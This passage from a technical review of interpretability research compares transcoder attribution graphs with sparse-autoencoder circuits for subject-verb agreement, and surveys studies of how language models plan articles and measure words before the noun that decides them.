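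Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and, under the rule in Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode, keeps the highest-ranked ones as long as their running total stays within a threshold, usually 80%. In this graph, "plural verb next", "plural noun" and "keys" make up 73% of the total. A fourth node would bring it to 82%, so only those three remain. The attractor, "cabinet", is removed along with its "singular noun" feature. Influence ignores signs, so that feature is removed because its effect is small, not because it opposes the correct verb. As a result, the pruned graph doesn't show that "cabinet" pushed the model towards "is".

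A second round removes edges. It scores each edge by its share of the receiving node's input multiplied by that node's influence, and keeps the strongest edges up to a threshold. Harrasse and colleagues set the threshold at 95%, as do Hanna and colleagues in their worked example. Ameisen and colleagues use 98%, and report that pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The joint review of 2025 found that graphs of a given final size were best when the transcoder had five to ten times as many active features as the pruned graph would keep, so it is better to leave some of the simplification to pruning.

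### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two measures of how much of a graph the error nodes account for. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates the definitions of both.

The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from input tokens to the output through features. In the invented graph, the two tokens have a combined influence of 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60 and the two errors have 0.40, so the replacement score is 0.60.

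The graph completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. It takes the fraction that comes from tokens and features instead of errors, and averages these fractions over nodes, weighted by influence. The fraction is 0.80 for the output, 0.75 for "plural verb next", and 1 for the two noun features. If the output has a weight of 1, the score is

(1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 1 + 0.12 × 1) / (1 + 0.80 + 0.48 + 0.12) = 2.0 / 2.4 ≈ 0.83

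A high graph completeness score is good, whereas for circuit completeness, the ablation score defined earlier, lower is better.

The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from errors, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps only 41%. This fits Ameisen and colleagues' comparison for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the CLT and PLT graphs had similar completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

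In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors. The invented graph's replacement score falls from 0.60 to 0.48 because only the path from "keys" is left. On a real prompt that asked for an acronym, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased completeness from 0.70 to 0.87, but also increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236.

Both scores are computed from the graph, without ablating the original model. They measure how much of the graph's influence runs through features, not whether those features are interpretable or whether the original model works the way the graph shows. Scores from different prompts may not be comparable either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, which builds its graphs from SAEs, found that both scores rose with the length of the conversation. The glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the website Neuronpedia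 uses the same two names for scores that count only the features a user has grouped.

### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and many of them do nearly the same thing. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The prompt called for an acronym, so only the word's initial D mattered, and they merged the three features into one supernode. In an agreement graph, features for plural nouns, for nouns ending in "-s" and for household objects in the plural might all be merged into a supernode labeled "plural subject".

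The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the total input each receiving feature gets from the source group. Features that get more of their input from outside their own group have more weight in the average.

Grouping features is hard to avoid with transcoders, because their features are often narrower than the concept of interest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A "say *are*" feature could be split in the same way. But grouping depends on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it by clustering and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. "Plural subject" is also a stronger label than "plural noun", and a person who already expects the model to identify the subject may choose it too readily. Ameisen and colleagues also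 don't score their supernode diagrams, from which they often deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting features.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. In the invented graph, multiplying "plural noun" at "keys" by −1 changes its contribution from 1.2 to −1.2. The pre-activation of "plural verb next" then falls from 1.4 to −1.0, so that feature switches off, and the logit difference should fall from 3.5 to 0.7, the part that comes from the late error.

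With a CLT, adding a feature's decoder vectors at every layer during a run risks counting its effect twice, because the original MLP in layer 3 may already respond to what the feature adds in layer 2. Constrained patching avoids this by calculating in advance what the MLP outputs would be with the changed feature, over a chosen range of layers, and holding them at those values. Beyond the range, the original MLPs respond to the change as usual. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features layer by layer within the range. This captures the changed feature's effects on later features in the range, but errors from the repeated encoding and decoding can accumulate. Circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching.

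Ameisen and colleagues prefer to check a graph with constrained patching, but they note that part of the check is nearly automatic. The drop in the "plural verb next" feature follows from the same decoder and encoder vectors that produced the edge. The experiment mainly tests whether the effect continues past that feature to the choice between "are" and "is". They also hold attention patterns fixed, so these experiments cannot show whether a feature helps an attention head find the subject.

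The result also depends on how much a feature is changed. Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the output, and researchers commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original value instead. Hanna and colleagues did this when they asked Gemma 2 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features to ten times their original values, the model's top answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This shows that the features can control the answer, but such large changes are weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them at normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues also picked the layer range with the largest effect for each supernode, which makes their tests easier to pass.

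### What circuit-tracer supports

Circuit-tracer computes, prunes and displays graphs and runs interventions, but it does not train transcoders. Hanna and colleagues open their paper with a graph for "The keys on the cabinet". The latest release, version 0.5.0 of April 2026, works with these models, according to the *circuit-tracer* documentation and Decode Research's release notes:

| Model (parameters) | PLTs | CLTs |
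|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Yes | Yes, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Yes | Yes, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | Yes | Not listed |
| Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) | Yes | Not listed |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | Not listed | Yes |

Users can add transcoders they have trained themselves. They can also run the library in a browser through Neuronpedia, without programming, for Gemma 2 (2B) and Qwen3 (4B).

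Until version 0.3.1 (January 2026), the library miscalculated errors for skip transcoders, a variant that adds a linear path from the MLP layer's input to its output. The library ignored this path, which made the error nodes too large. Replacement scores are therefore unreliable for older Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 graphs that used skip transcoders.

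## How does a transcoder graph of subject-verb agreement differ from an autoencoder circuit?

Marks and colleagues published SAE circuits for subject-verb agreement in 2024. A year later, Hanna and colleagues opened their *circuit-tracer* paper with a transcoder graph for "The keys on the cabinet". The two look similar because both are networks of sparse features that lead to a choice of verb. But their arrows mean different things, and only Marks and colleagues report ablation tests for theirs.

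### The autoencoder circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters. Yao and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues also found agreement circuits in Gemma 2 (2B), the model used for the "keys" graph, and that the circuits in both models had fewer than 250 nodes.

The prompts were minimal pairs for four kinds of sentence:

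| Structure | One prompt of a pair | Correct verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

For each feature, Marks and colleagues wanted to know how much the logit difference would change if the feature took its value from the other prompt of the pair. They estimated this change from gradients:

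effect ≈ (value in the other prompt − value in this prompt) × slope of the logit difference

A feature that is equally active in both prompts gets an effect of zero, however much it helps the model predict that a verb comes next. The pairing therefore removes features unrelated to number.

The formula assumes that the slope stays constant between the two values. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. So they used slopes at ten points between the two prompts, which was slower but more accurate.

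They examined agreement across a relative clause most closely. They kept the 86 nodes with an average effect above 0.1 and labelled the features by hand. At the subject, early-layer features detect whether the noun is singular or plural. At the next position, other features detect the start of the relative clause. At the clause's last word, attention brings in the subject's number, and late features promote singular or plural verb forms.

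The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of its features with the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, including many that detect the start of either kind of phrase. The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause overlapped less with the latter. Pythia-70M thus seems to use mostly the same method for agreement across both kinds of phrase, at least in sentences built from templates.

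The evidence for the labelled circuit is limited. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour, although Marks and colleagues report that fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour across their tasks. They also measured faithfulness only from the model's third layer onwards, because earlier features often respond to particular words that might not appear in the test sentences. The score therefore does not test the number detectors in the first two layers.

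Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, re-examined Pythia-70M with new SAEs and found three kinds of features: "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. Features for singular nouns and verbs had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of that mark, and they report similar results for Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.1 (8B). They also found that some of the features Pythia-70M activates on plural nouns don't affect the verb, so a feature's label alone is poor evidence that it belongs in the circuit.

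### The graph for "The keys on the cabinet"

Hanna and colleagues' figure shows a graph of Gemma 2's prediction after "The keys on the cabinet", with the features grouped into labelled supernodes. A display next to the graph shows the passages that most activate a single feature and the tokens it makes more or less likely. They write that this feature "appears to fire on the ends of plural noun subjects".

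That description allows two readings. The feature might be active at "keys", the end of the plural noun, in which case it could be little more than a plural-noun detector. Or it might be active at "cabinet", the end of the whole subject phrase. The second case would be much more interesting if the feature was active at a singular noun because the whole phrase is plural, which would have to reflect some syntax. The prompt "The key on the cabinets" would help to separate the two, since a plural-noun detector should become active at "cabinets" and a feature for the number of the whole phrase should stay inactive throughout.

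Hanna and colleagues don't compare their transcoder graph of subject-verb agreement with an autoencoder circuit. They also don't give a replacement score for the graph or specify whether its features come from per-layer transcoders or a cross-layer transcoder. The graph illustrates what the software produces, and the paper contains no ablation test of it. Their intervention experiments concern state capitals and switching from Spanish to English.

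### Point by point

| | SAE circuit (Marks and colleagues) | Transcoder graph (Hanna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Where features sit | Residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs | MLP layers only |
| Prompts | Average over many pairs | One prompt |
| Meaning of an edge | Estimated effect on the logit difference through that connection | Contribution to the target's input |
| Accuracy of edges | Approximate, for the original model | Exact, for the local replacement model |
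| Inside an MLP layer | Original neurons | Transcoder features |
| Attention | Separate nodes | Part of the edges, with frozen patterns |
| Reported tests on agreement | Faithfulness and circuit completeness | None |

An edge in a transcoder graph measures how much one feature contributes to another, while an edge in Marks and colleagues' SAE circuits measures how much that contribution changes the output. In the invented example from the previous section, "plural noun" at "keys" contributed 1.2 to "plural verb next", and each unit of "plural verb next" added 2.0 to the logit difference. The transcoder edge is therefore 1.2. Suppose SAE features had the same numbers. "Plural noun" is inactive in the singular prompt, so setting it to its value there, zero, would lower the logit difference by 1.2 × 2.0 = 2.4, and the size of the SAE edge would be 2.4. If "plural verb next" had no effect on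 the output, the transcoder edge would still be 1.2, but the SAE edge would be zero.

The same example shows why the SAE edges are only estimates. In the singular prompt, "singular noun" also becomes active at the subject, with an estimated effect of another 2.4 drop. The two estimates add up to 4.8, but "plural verb next" starts at 1.4 and can't go below zero, so the real drop through this feature is only 2.8. Checking the slope at several points, as Marks and colleagues did, reduces this error. A transcoder graph avoids it because its task is easier. Its edges divide up an activation that has already occurred on one prompt, and don't predict what would happen if the subject were singular.

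Exact edges are not necessarily more informative about the original model. Marks and colleagues' gradients pass through the attention layer, including the part that sets the attention pattern. If a feature for the start of a relative clause helps a head attend to the subject, their SAE circuit can include that influence. A transcoder graph would leave it out because it holds the attention pattern fixed. Features that detect the start of a phrase are therefore among the parts of the SAE circuit most likely to shrink or disappear in a transcoder graph.

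SAE circuits can also be computed with frozen nonlinearities. *RelP* (2025) recomputes Marks and colleagues' circuits from the same SAEs using relevance patching. As Yao and colleagues explain it, relevance patching holds each nonlinearity at its value on the prompt and computes gradients in the resulting linear model. An SAE circuit built this way is closer to a transcoder graph in how its effects are calculated, but its nodes are still SAE features.

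The clearest advantage of transcoders remains their handling of MLP layers. In an SAE circuit, a link across an MLP layer runs through the original neurons instead of readable features, and its slope is an average over the prompts. Like transcoder graphs, SAE circuits have error nodes, which appear at all three places in each layer. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M.

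### Features that only persist

SAEs on the residual stream also add nodes that represent no new computation. Suppose an MLP layer writes "plural" at "keys" early in the model, and an attention head reads it four layers later. The information stays in the residual stream, and each layer's SAE can have its own feature for it, so the circuit may contain four or five "plural noun" nodes in a row that only show the information is still there. In a transcoder graph, the residual stream is part of the edge, so one edge can run from the feature that wrote the information to a later feature that uses it.

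Marks and colleagues' 19 SAEs have about 1,860 active features per token, of which about 420 are in the residual stream. Most are left out of the circuit because their activations barely differ between the paired prompts or barely affect the verb. But a plural feature that persists across layers differs between the prompts at every layer, so the pairing can't remove it. When computing edges between residual-stream features, Marks and colleagues subtract effects that pass through attention or MLP nodes. This prevents double counting along the edges but leaves the repeated nodes in place.

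Transcoders don't always give shorter chains, because PLTs can also repeat a feature from layer to layer, as in the chain of Copenhagen features described earlier. The extra SAE nodes also have some value, because features in the attention outputs show what each attention layer has added to a position. In agreement, the subject's number arrives at this step, and a transcoder graph has no node for it.

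### One sentence or many

Averaging over pairs removes details specific to one sentence. A feature that responds only to "keys" has a large effect in a few pairs and none in the rest, so its average is small. A graph for one prompt keeps that feature if it matters there, but does not distinguish it from a feature for plural nouns in general. Hanna and colleagues write that it is still unknown how to combine circuits for individual prompts into one mechanism for a task. Their method needs only a prompt, whereas Marks and colleagues needed a dataset and a measure of the behaviour. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

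One weakness of an averaged circuit is that it can mix mechanisms. Marks and colleagues built a circuit for another grammatical choice, the "to" that introduces an infinitive. It contained one mechanism for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects that come before it, as in "They asked us to". Both influenced the final layer without fully merging. A graph of either sentence wouldn't show both mechanisms at full strength, but the averaged circuit doesn't show which one a given sentence uses.

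Solinsky and Pakhomov's result points to a problem specific to single-prompt graphs. If the singular is just the absence of plural features, the model predicts "is" after "The key" mainly because those features are inactive. An inactive feature has zero activation, so all its edges are zero and it never appears in an attribution graph. A paired circuit can include it because it is active in the other prompt. The joint review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath lists the general problem as an open question: attribution graphs explain why a model did one thing, but not why it didn't do another. Graphs of plural prompts may therefore be much more informative about agreement than graphs of singular ones.

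Only one study seems to have compared the two methods on the same model, and its example involved factual recall rather than grammar. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) tested Gemma 2 (2B) on who won the German basketball league in 2022 and in 2024. The SAE circuit and the transcoder graphs contained similar time-related features in the higher layers. But the SAE circuit had few nodes in lower layers such as 4 to 7, where the transcoders had features both for time in general and for particular years. The comparison is described as preliminary and covers a single question, but it suggests that the choice of method can affect which layers appear to be involved.

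### Other kinds of grammar

Users had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review, and some may well concern grammar. But the research literature seems to contain no transcoder graphs of gender agreement, words like "any" that need a negative context, garden-path sentences, or questions with a displaced object. The main exception to the general lack of transcoder work on grammar is *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which studies articles and verb forms.

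Part of the reason may be that BLiMP, a standard source of grammatical test items, compares the probabilities of whole sentences, whereas an attribution graph explains one next-token prediction. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. To use these pairs for attribution graphs, researchers would first have to find the word where each pair diverges and rewrite the test as a choice at that point.

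Garden-path sentences have SAE circuits. These sentences lead the reader towards a wrong analysis, as in "While the boy ate the cake fell", where "the cake" first looks like the object of "ate". In "The judge believed the witness was lying", "the witness" first looks like the object of "believed". *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) traced both types, known as NP/Z and NP/S, with Marks and colleagues' kind of circuit:

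| Structure | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| NP/Z ("While the boy ate the cake fell") | 65 features | 182 features |
| NP/S ("The judge believed the witness was lying") | 155 features | 179 features |

The circuits include features that favour the correct analysis and others that favour the misleading one. The NP/Z circuits were similar in the two models. The two models' feature counts are not directly comparable, because the study used a stricter threshold for Gemma 2 to keep the features few enough to label by hand.

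Research on filler-gap dependencies has mostly used a different tool. In such a dependency, a word or phrase (the filler) appears away from its usual place and leaves a gap there, as in "I know what she smiled at", where "what" is the object of "at". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a single direction **a** in the model's activations. Let **b** be the activation vector for a sentence without a filler and **s** the vector for a matching sentence with one. DAS replaces **b** with

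**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**

This changes **b** only along the direction **a**. Training adjusts **a** until the model continues the first sentence as if it had a filler.

They applied DAS to seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and topicalisation ("The bagel, I liked"), in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Directions learned on some constructions also worked on others. The control was subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The boys that the man liked", where the subject and verb are about as far apart as the filler and gap. The filler-gap directions had significantly less effect on these sentences. Even a well-tested agreement circuit may therefore reveal little about how a model handles fillers and gaps.

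Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the approach with a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 12. They found some transfer between questions and topicalisation, but it varied with the words used, and the model needed far more data than children do.

Researchers have also used DAS to study islands, structures that block a filler-gap dependency. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, while "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, although both link two verb phrases with "and". In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) compared 25 language models with ratings from 442 people and found correlations of 0.54 to 0.80. They then examined GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B with 33 sentence templates. The more a model treated a template as allowing a gap, the better directions learned from ordinary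 questions worked on it. This suggests that islands block the usual mechanism and don't require a separate one. To check that DAS wasn't just fitting whatever labels it was given, Boguraev and Mahowald compared each direction with one trained on reversed labels.

Their results also fit the division of labour seen in agreement. Attention had its effect before the MLP layers did, which suggests that attention moves the information and the MLP layers process it. But DAS needs a researcher to name the property in advance. It also gives a direction at one place in the model without showing which earlier components produced it or which later ones use it, links that transcoder graphs could supply.

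Other studies of agreement examine larger or less interpretable parts of models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tests seven models on BLiMP and similar benchmarks and reports that different kinds of agreement rely on the same units. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), strengthening or weakening a few attention heads in Pythia-1B changed its BLiMP scores, and all the gains in subject-verb agreement came from sentences with a distracting phrase between the subject and verb.

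Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, copied the outputs of attention heads between prompts in 29 languages. The model relied on similar heads for languages whose verbs change with person and number. English resembled these languages most in the third-person singular, where its own verbs change. The task was to conjugate a verb, with the subject pronoun directly before the answer, so the results don't show whether the same heads can find the subject when an attractor separates it from the verb.

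## What happens when the word that decides the form comes later?

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb's form depends on the subject, "keys", which the model has already read. Other choices depend on a word that the model has not written yet. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the article should be "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". To choose reliably, the model needs some representation of the noun before it writes the article.

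*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, is the main transcoder study of such choices. They define latent planning by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to write a particular later word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write something beforehand that suits that word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would probably write "is" anyway, so only the first condition holds. An article or verb that has to match a later word tests the second condition.

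### Four tasks

| Task | Prompt | Later word that decides the form | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English article (a/an) | Someone who handles financial records is | accountant | an |
| English verb (is/are) | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | 1 | is |
| Spanish article (el/la) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | pulpo ("octopus") | el |
| Chinese measure word | (in translation) In the pond, there swam four | yú ("fish") | tiáo |

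The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, not its number or gender, so it is agreement only in a loose sense. The verb task involves number, and the Spanish task involves gender. Chinese requires a measure word between a numeral and a noun, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the noun determines which measure word to use.

Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 a/an prompts about professions and everyday objects, of which 105 call for "an". They also used 360 is/are prompts, 411 Spanish prompts and 10 Chinese sentences. The a/an and Spanish prompts each begin with a completed example, because without one the models often didn't continue with an article.

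The study examines five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders with about 164,000 features per layer. It uses the standard method to build an attribution graph for every example, starting from the most likely next tokens rather than from the logit difference between the two forms.

### Which models choose the rarer form

All the models chose "a" on over 80% of the prompts that called for it. "An" was much harder:

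| Model | Prompts that need "an" | Prompts that need "is" | Features for the coming noun, on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always "a" | Mostly "are" | Very few |
| 4B | Partly correct | Just below chance | Many when correct, far fewer when wrong |
| 8B | Better than 4B, worse than 14B | All correct | Many when correct, far fewer when wrong |
| 14B | Over 80% correct | All correct | Many in both cases |

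The small models could usually predict the word that should come later. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right verb in the is/are task, every model gave the right number. The smaller models gave it even after the wrong verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14B model and a 32B model, which they tested without transcoders, were much less accurate after the wrong verb. In these larger models, the number affects the verb, but the verb also affects the number. After a mistaken "is", the models tended to write "1" whatever the subtraction gave.

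Performance depends on both model size and instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Versions of the same models without instruction tuning did slightly better on "an" from 1.7B upwards and much worse on "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the a/an prompts resemble ordinary text, while the is/are prompts involve arithmetic, which is a focus of instruction tuning.

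Other experiments have found that the coming noun affects the article in smaller models too. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without transcoders. For pairs such as "elephant" and "whale", they took the average difference in activations between questions with one answer and questions with the other. They added 1.5 times this difference at a single token near the end of a question. In all 23 models, this changed how often the answer contained the target noun and made the matching article before it more frequent. Their prompts were easier, since they showed one example of each article and used questions that small models could mostly answer. They also measured a shift in frequency, not whether the model got "an" right unaided. The 14B threshold is therefore specific to Hanna and Ameisen's prompts and to the Qwen3 family.

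### The planned word in the graphs

In a typical graph from the 14B model, features for accountants are active at "is", the last word of the prompt. They feed into features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, "acc", and those activate features that promote "an". The accountant features are also active on ordinary mentions of accountants, so they seem to represent the word or idea in general.

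To avoid searching every graph by hand, Hanna and Ameisen classify a feature as a planning feature if it is active at the last token of the prompt and meets one of two criteria:

- It promotes the planned word or the beginning of that word.
- The planned word appears in five of the ten passages that most activate it.

The rule found much the same features as a manual search. The rule doesn't involve the article, so it doesn't show whether these features affect the choice between "a" and "an".

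The graphs give some evidence that planning features influence the choice between "a" and "an". On prompts that need "an", more of the influence in the graph ran through planning features when the model answered correctly than when it answered "a". On prompts that need "a", the difference was smaller and went the other way. Planning features never carried a large share of the influence, which Hanna and Ameisen explain by noting that much of it runs through features that promote both articles because an article should come next. Tracing the logit difference between "an" and "a" would have largely cancelled those features out.

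In the is/are graphs, the models had planning features mainly for the numbers 1 to 3, and most often for 1. The features for 1 activated others that promote "is". Hanna and Ameisen couldn't tell whether the models lack such features for larger numbers or the transcoders missed them.

### Removing and strengthening the planned word

To test the graphs, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features in the original model and measured the probability of the correct form. They set the features to zero where a model's answer had been correct and multiplied them by five where it had been wrong.

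On prompts that need "an", setting the planning features to zero made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Multiplying them also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that these models have the later steps of the mechanism but often don't activate the planning features strongly enough. On prompts that need "a", both changes had almost no effect.

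As a control, they made the same changes to an equal number of randomly chosen features active at the same token. Setting random features to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help. The control matters most for the multiplication, because such a large change could have disturbed the model in many ways.

The is/are task showed the same asymmetry, with effects only on prompts that need "is", but this is harder to interpret because those prompts also have more planning features. For a/an, the two kinds of prompt have roughly equal numbers of planning features, so the number can't explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen propose that the models default to the more common form and need the planned word only to override it. The default depends on the task. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that it is the singular when the subject comes first, but in these subtraction prompts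 it is "are", since most of the answers are greater than 1.

A single attribution graph can mislead readers about which features the answer depends on. For a prompt that needs "a", the graph may show features for "therapist" leading to the article, just as the accountant features lead to "an". But removing the therapist features would probably leave the answer unchanged, because the model would write "a" by default.

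### Does "accountant" promote "an" directly?

These experiments are consistent with two mechanisms. The accountant features might add to the score of "an" directly, because their decoder vectors happen to point partly in the direction of its unembedding vector. Combined with other features that promote both articles, this would be enough for "an" to outscore "a". Alternatively, the accountant features might activate intermediate "say *an*" features, which then promote "an".

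To distinguish the two, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features at their original values. A direct effect would remain, but an effect that acts through other features would disappear.

Suppose an "accountant" feature has an activation of 2.0. Each unit adds 0.1 directly to the logit difference between "an" and "a", and 0.5 to a "say *an*" feature. Each unit of "say *an*" adds 1.5 to the logit difference. Everything else contributes −1.0, since "a" is the default. (All these numbers are invented.)

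| Run | Direct | Through "say *an*" | Everything else | Logit difference | Article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.7 | an |
| "Accountant" set to zero | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | a |
| "Accountant" set to zero, other features held fixed | 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | an |

Removing the "accountant" feature lowers the logit difference by 1.7 when the other features can change in response, but by only 0.2 when they are held fixed. If the feature promoted "an" only directly, the two drops would be equal.

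The real results are similar to this example. With the other features held fixed, setting the planning features to zero did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. The direct effects were also weak in the is/are task, though somewhat stronger than in the a/an task.

In another experiment, researchers strengthened planning features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Activating the "accountant" feature is therefore not enough to produce the article. The "say *an*" features probably also need input from features that signal an article is due.

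The test shows that connections between features have causal effects in the original model as well as in the local replacement model. These connections are simpler than the one from "keys" to the verb. The "accountant" and "say *an*" features are active at the same token, so the path between them need not pass through attention, and its weight is fixed apart from normalisation. Attention is still needed to bring in the information about financial records that activates "accountant".

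Holding all the other features fixed at once doesn't show which of them carry the effect. The evidence that the "say *an*" features carry it comes from the attribution graphs.

### Is "an accountant" stored as one unit?

A sceptic could say that the model isn't planning. Perhaps it treats "an accountant" as one long word that spans two tokens. It would then choose the whole phrase and write the first half, as it might with "Copenhagen".

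Hanna and Ameisen raise this objection and reply with evidence from the is/are task. Planning features also affect the verb in "there is 1 dog left", and it is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1" as a word. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns a different task and doesn't rule out stored phrases for articles.

Better evidence on articles comes from invented words, in a study that did not use transcoders. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) found a direction in the models' token embeddings that separates words that follow "an" from words that follow "a". They found it using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". This direction also correctly sorted nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

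They then created new tokens that differed only in their position along this direction, and placed them in a Chinese sentence for each model to translate into English. Moving a token from the consonant side to the vowel side usually changed the article from "a" to "an". The three models, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters, had never seen these tokens, so they could not have stored phrases containing them. The preference for "a" at one end was stronger than the preference for "an" at the other, which again suggests that "a" is the default.

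In the translation test, the prompt contains the word that decides the article. Kim and Lee also studied Wikipedia sentences in which that word had not yet appeared. They trained a linear map to predict it from the model's activations just before the article. In late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. Changing these activations only along the sound direction switched the article in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model, and in 86% of cases in a 70-billion-parameter model. These rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary text, because Kim and Lee kept only examples in which the model correctly predicted both the article and the next word.

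The choice of form may therefore depend on whether the planned word begins with a vowel sound, as "accountant", "engineer" and "owl" all do. The features for "acc" in Hanna and Ameisen's graph could supply that information. Kim and Lee note that their method doesn't identify the exact computation and call for a more circuit-level account.

The is/are task has a different alternative explanation, which Maar and colleagues call improvisation. A model might work out from "5 dogs" and "4 left" that a singular verb is needed, without representing the answer "1" at all. They tested this on Gemma 3 (27B) with questions whose answer was either 1 or 3, by changing activations at the question mark:

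| Correct answer | Verb switched | Number switched to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8% (to "are") | 0% |
| 3 | 9.4% (to "is") | 9.0% (to "1") |

On one prompt whose correct answer was 3, the change at the question mark led the model to write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When "is" was added to the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1", so the wrong verb alone can't explain the wrong number. The change must also have affected the planned answer. But this supports planning in only a small share of cases. When the correct answer was 1, the verb often changed but the number never became 3, which looks more like improvisation.

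### Beyond English agreement

The mechanism doesn't extend to every task that seems to require planning. When Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models complete rhyming couplets, a non-grammatical task, the larger models often represented the rhyme in advance but seldom adapted the preceding words to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with those that are common in the training text.

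Spanish gave the weakest results of the agreement tasks. The models chose "el" fairly reliably, but even the best model chose "la" on at most 60% of the prompts that needed it. Changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because there were few to change. The few that existed were active on the English word for the planned noun. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the model would need a further step to get from a feature for "octopus" to the masculine gender of "pulpo".

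Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the cause is the models' limited ability in Spanish. Kim and Lee had more success with a French model and an Italian one. Changing the sound direction switched the article in 75% of cases in the French model and 66% in the Italian one. But those choices, such as using "l'" instead of "le" or "la", depend on sound, so they don't show whether a model can plan for gender.

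In Chinese, the graphs contained features for planned nouns such as "bird" and "painting". They also contained features that promote measure words in general, but often none for the specific measure word the noun required. To test whether the planned noun still determined the measure word, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the planning features of one sentence and strengthened those of another. The model then produced the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

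With the other features held fixed, the effect was about half as large. This direct effect was larger than for "an", perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The rest of the effect must run through later MLP layers. Where the graph shows no feature for it, part of the agreement mechanism is in the transcoders' errors.

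## How does number get from the subject to the verb, and do the graphs explain it?

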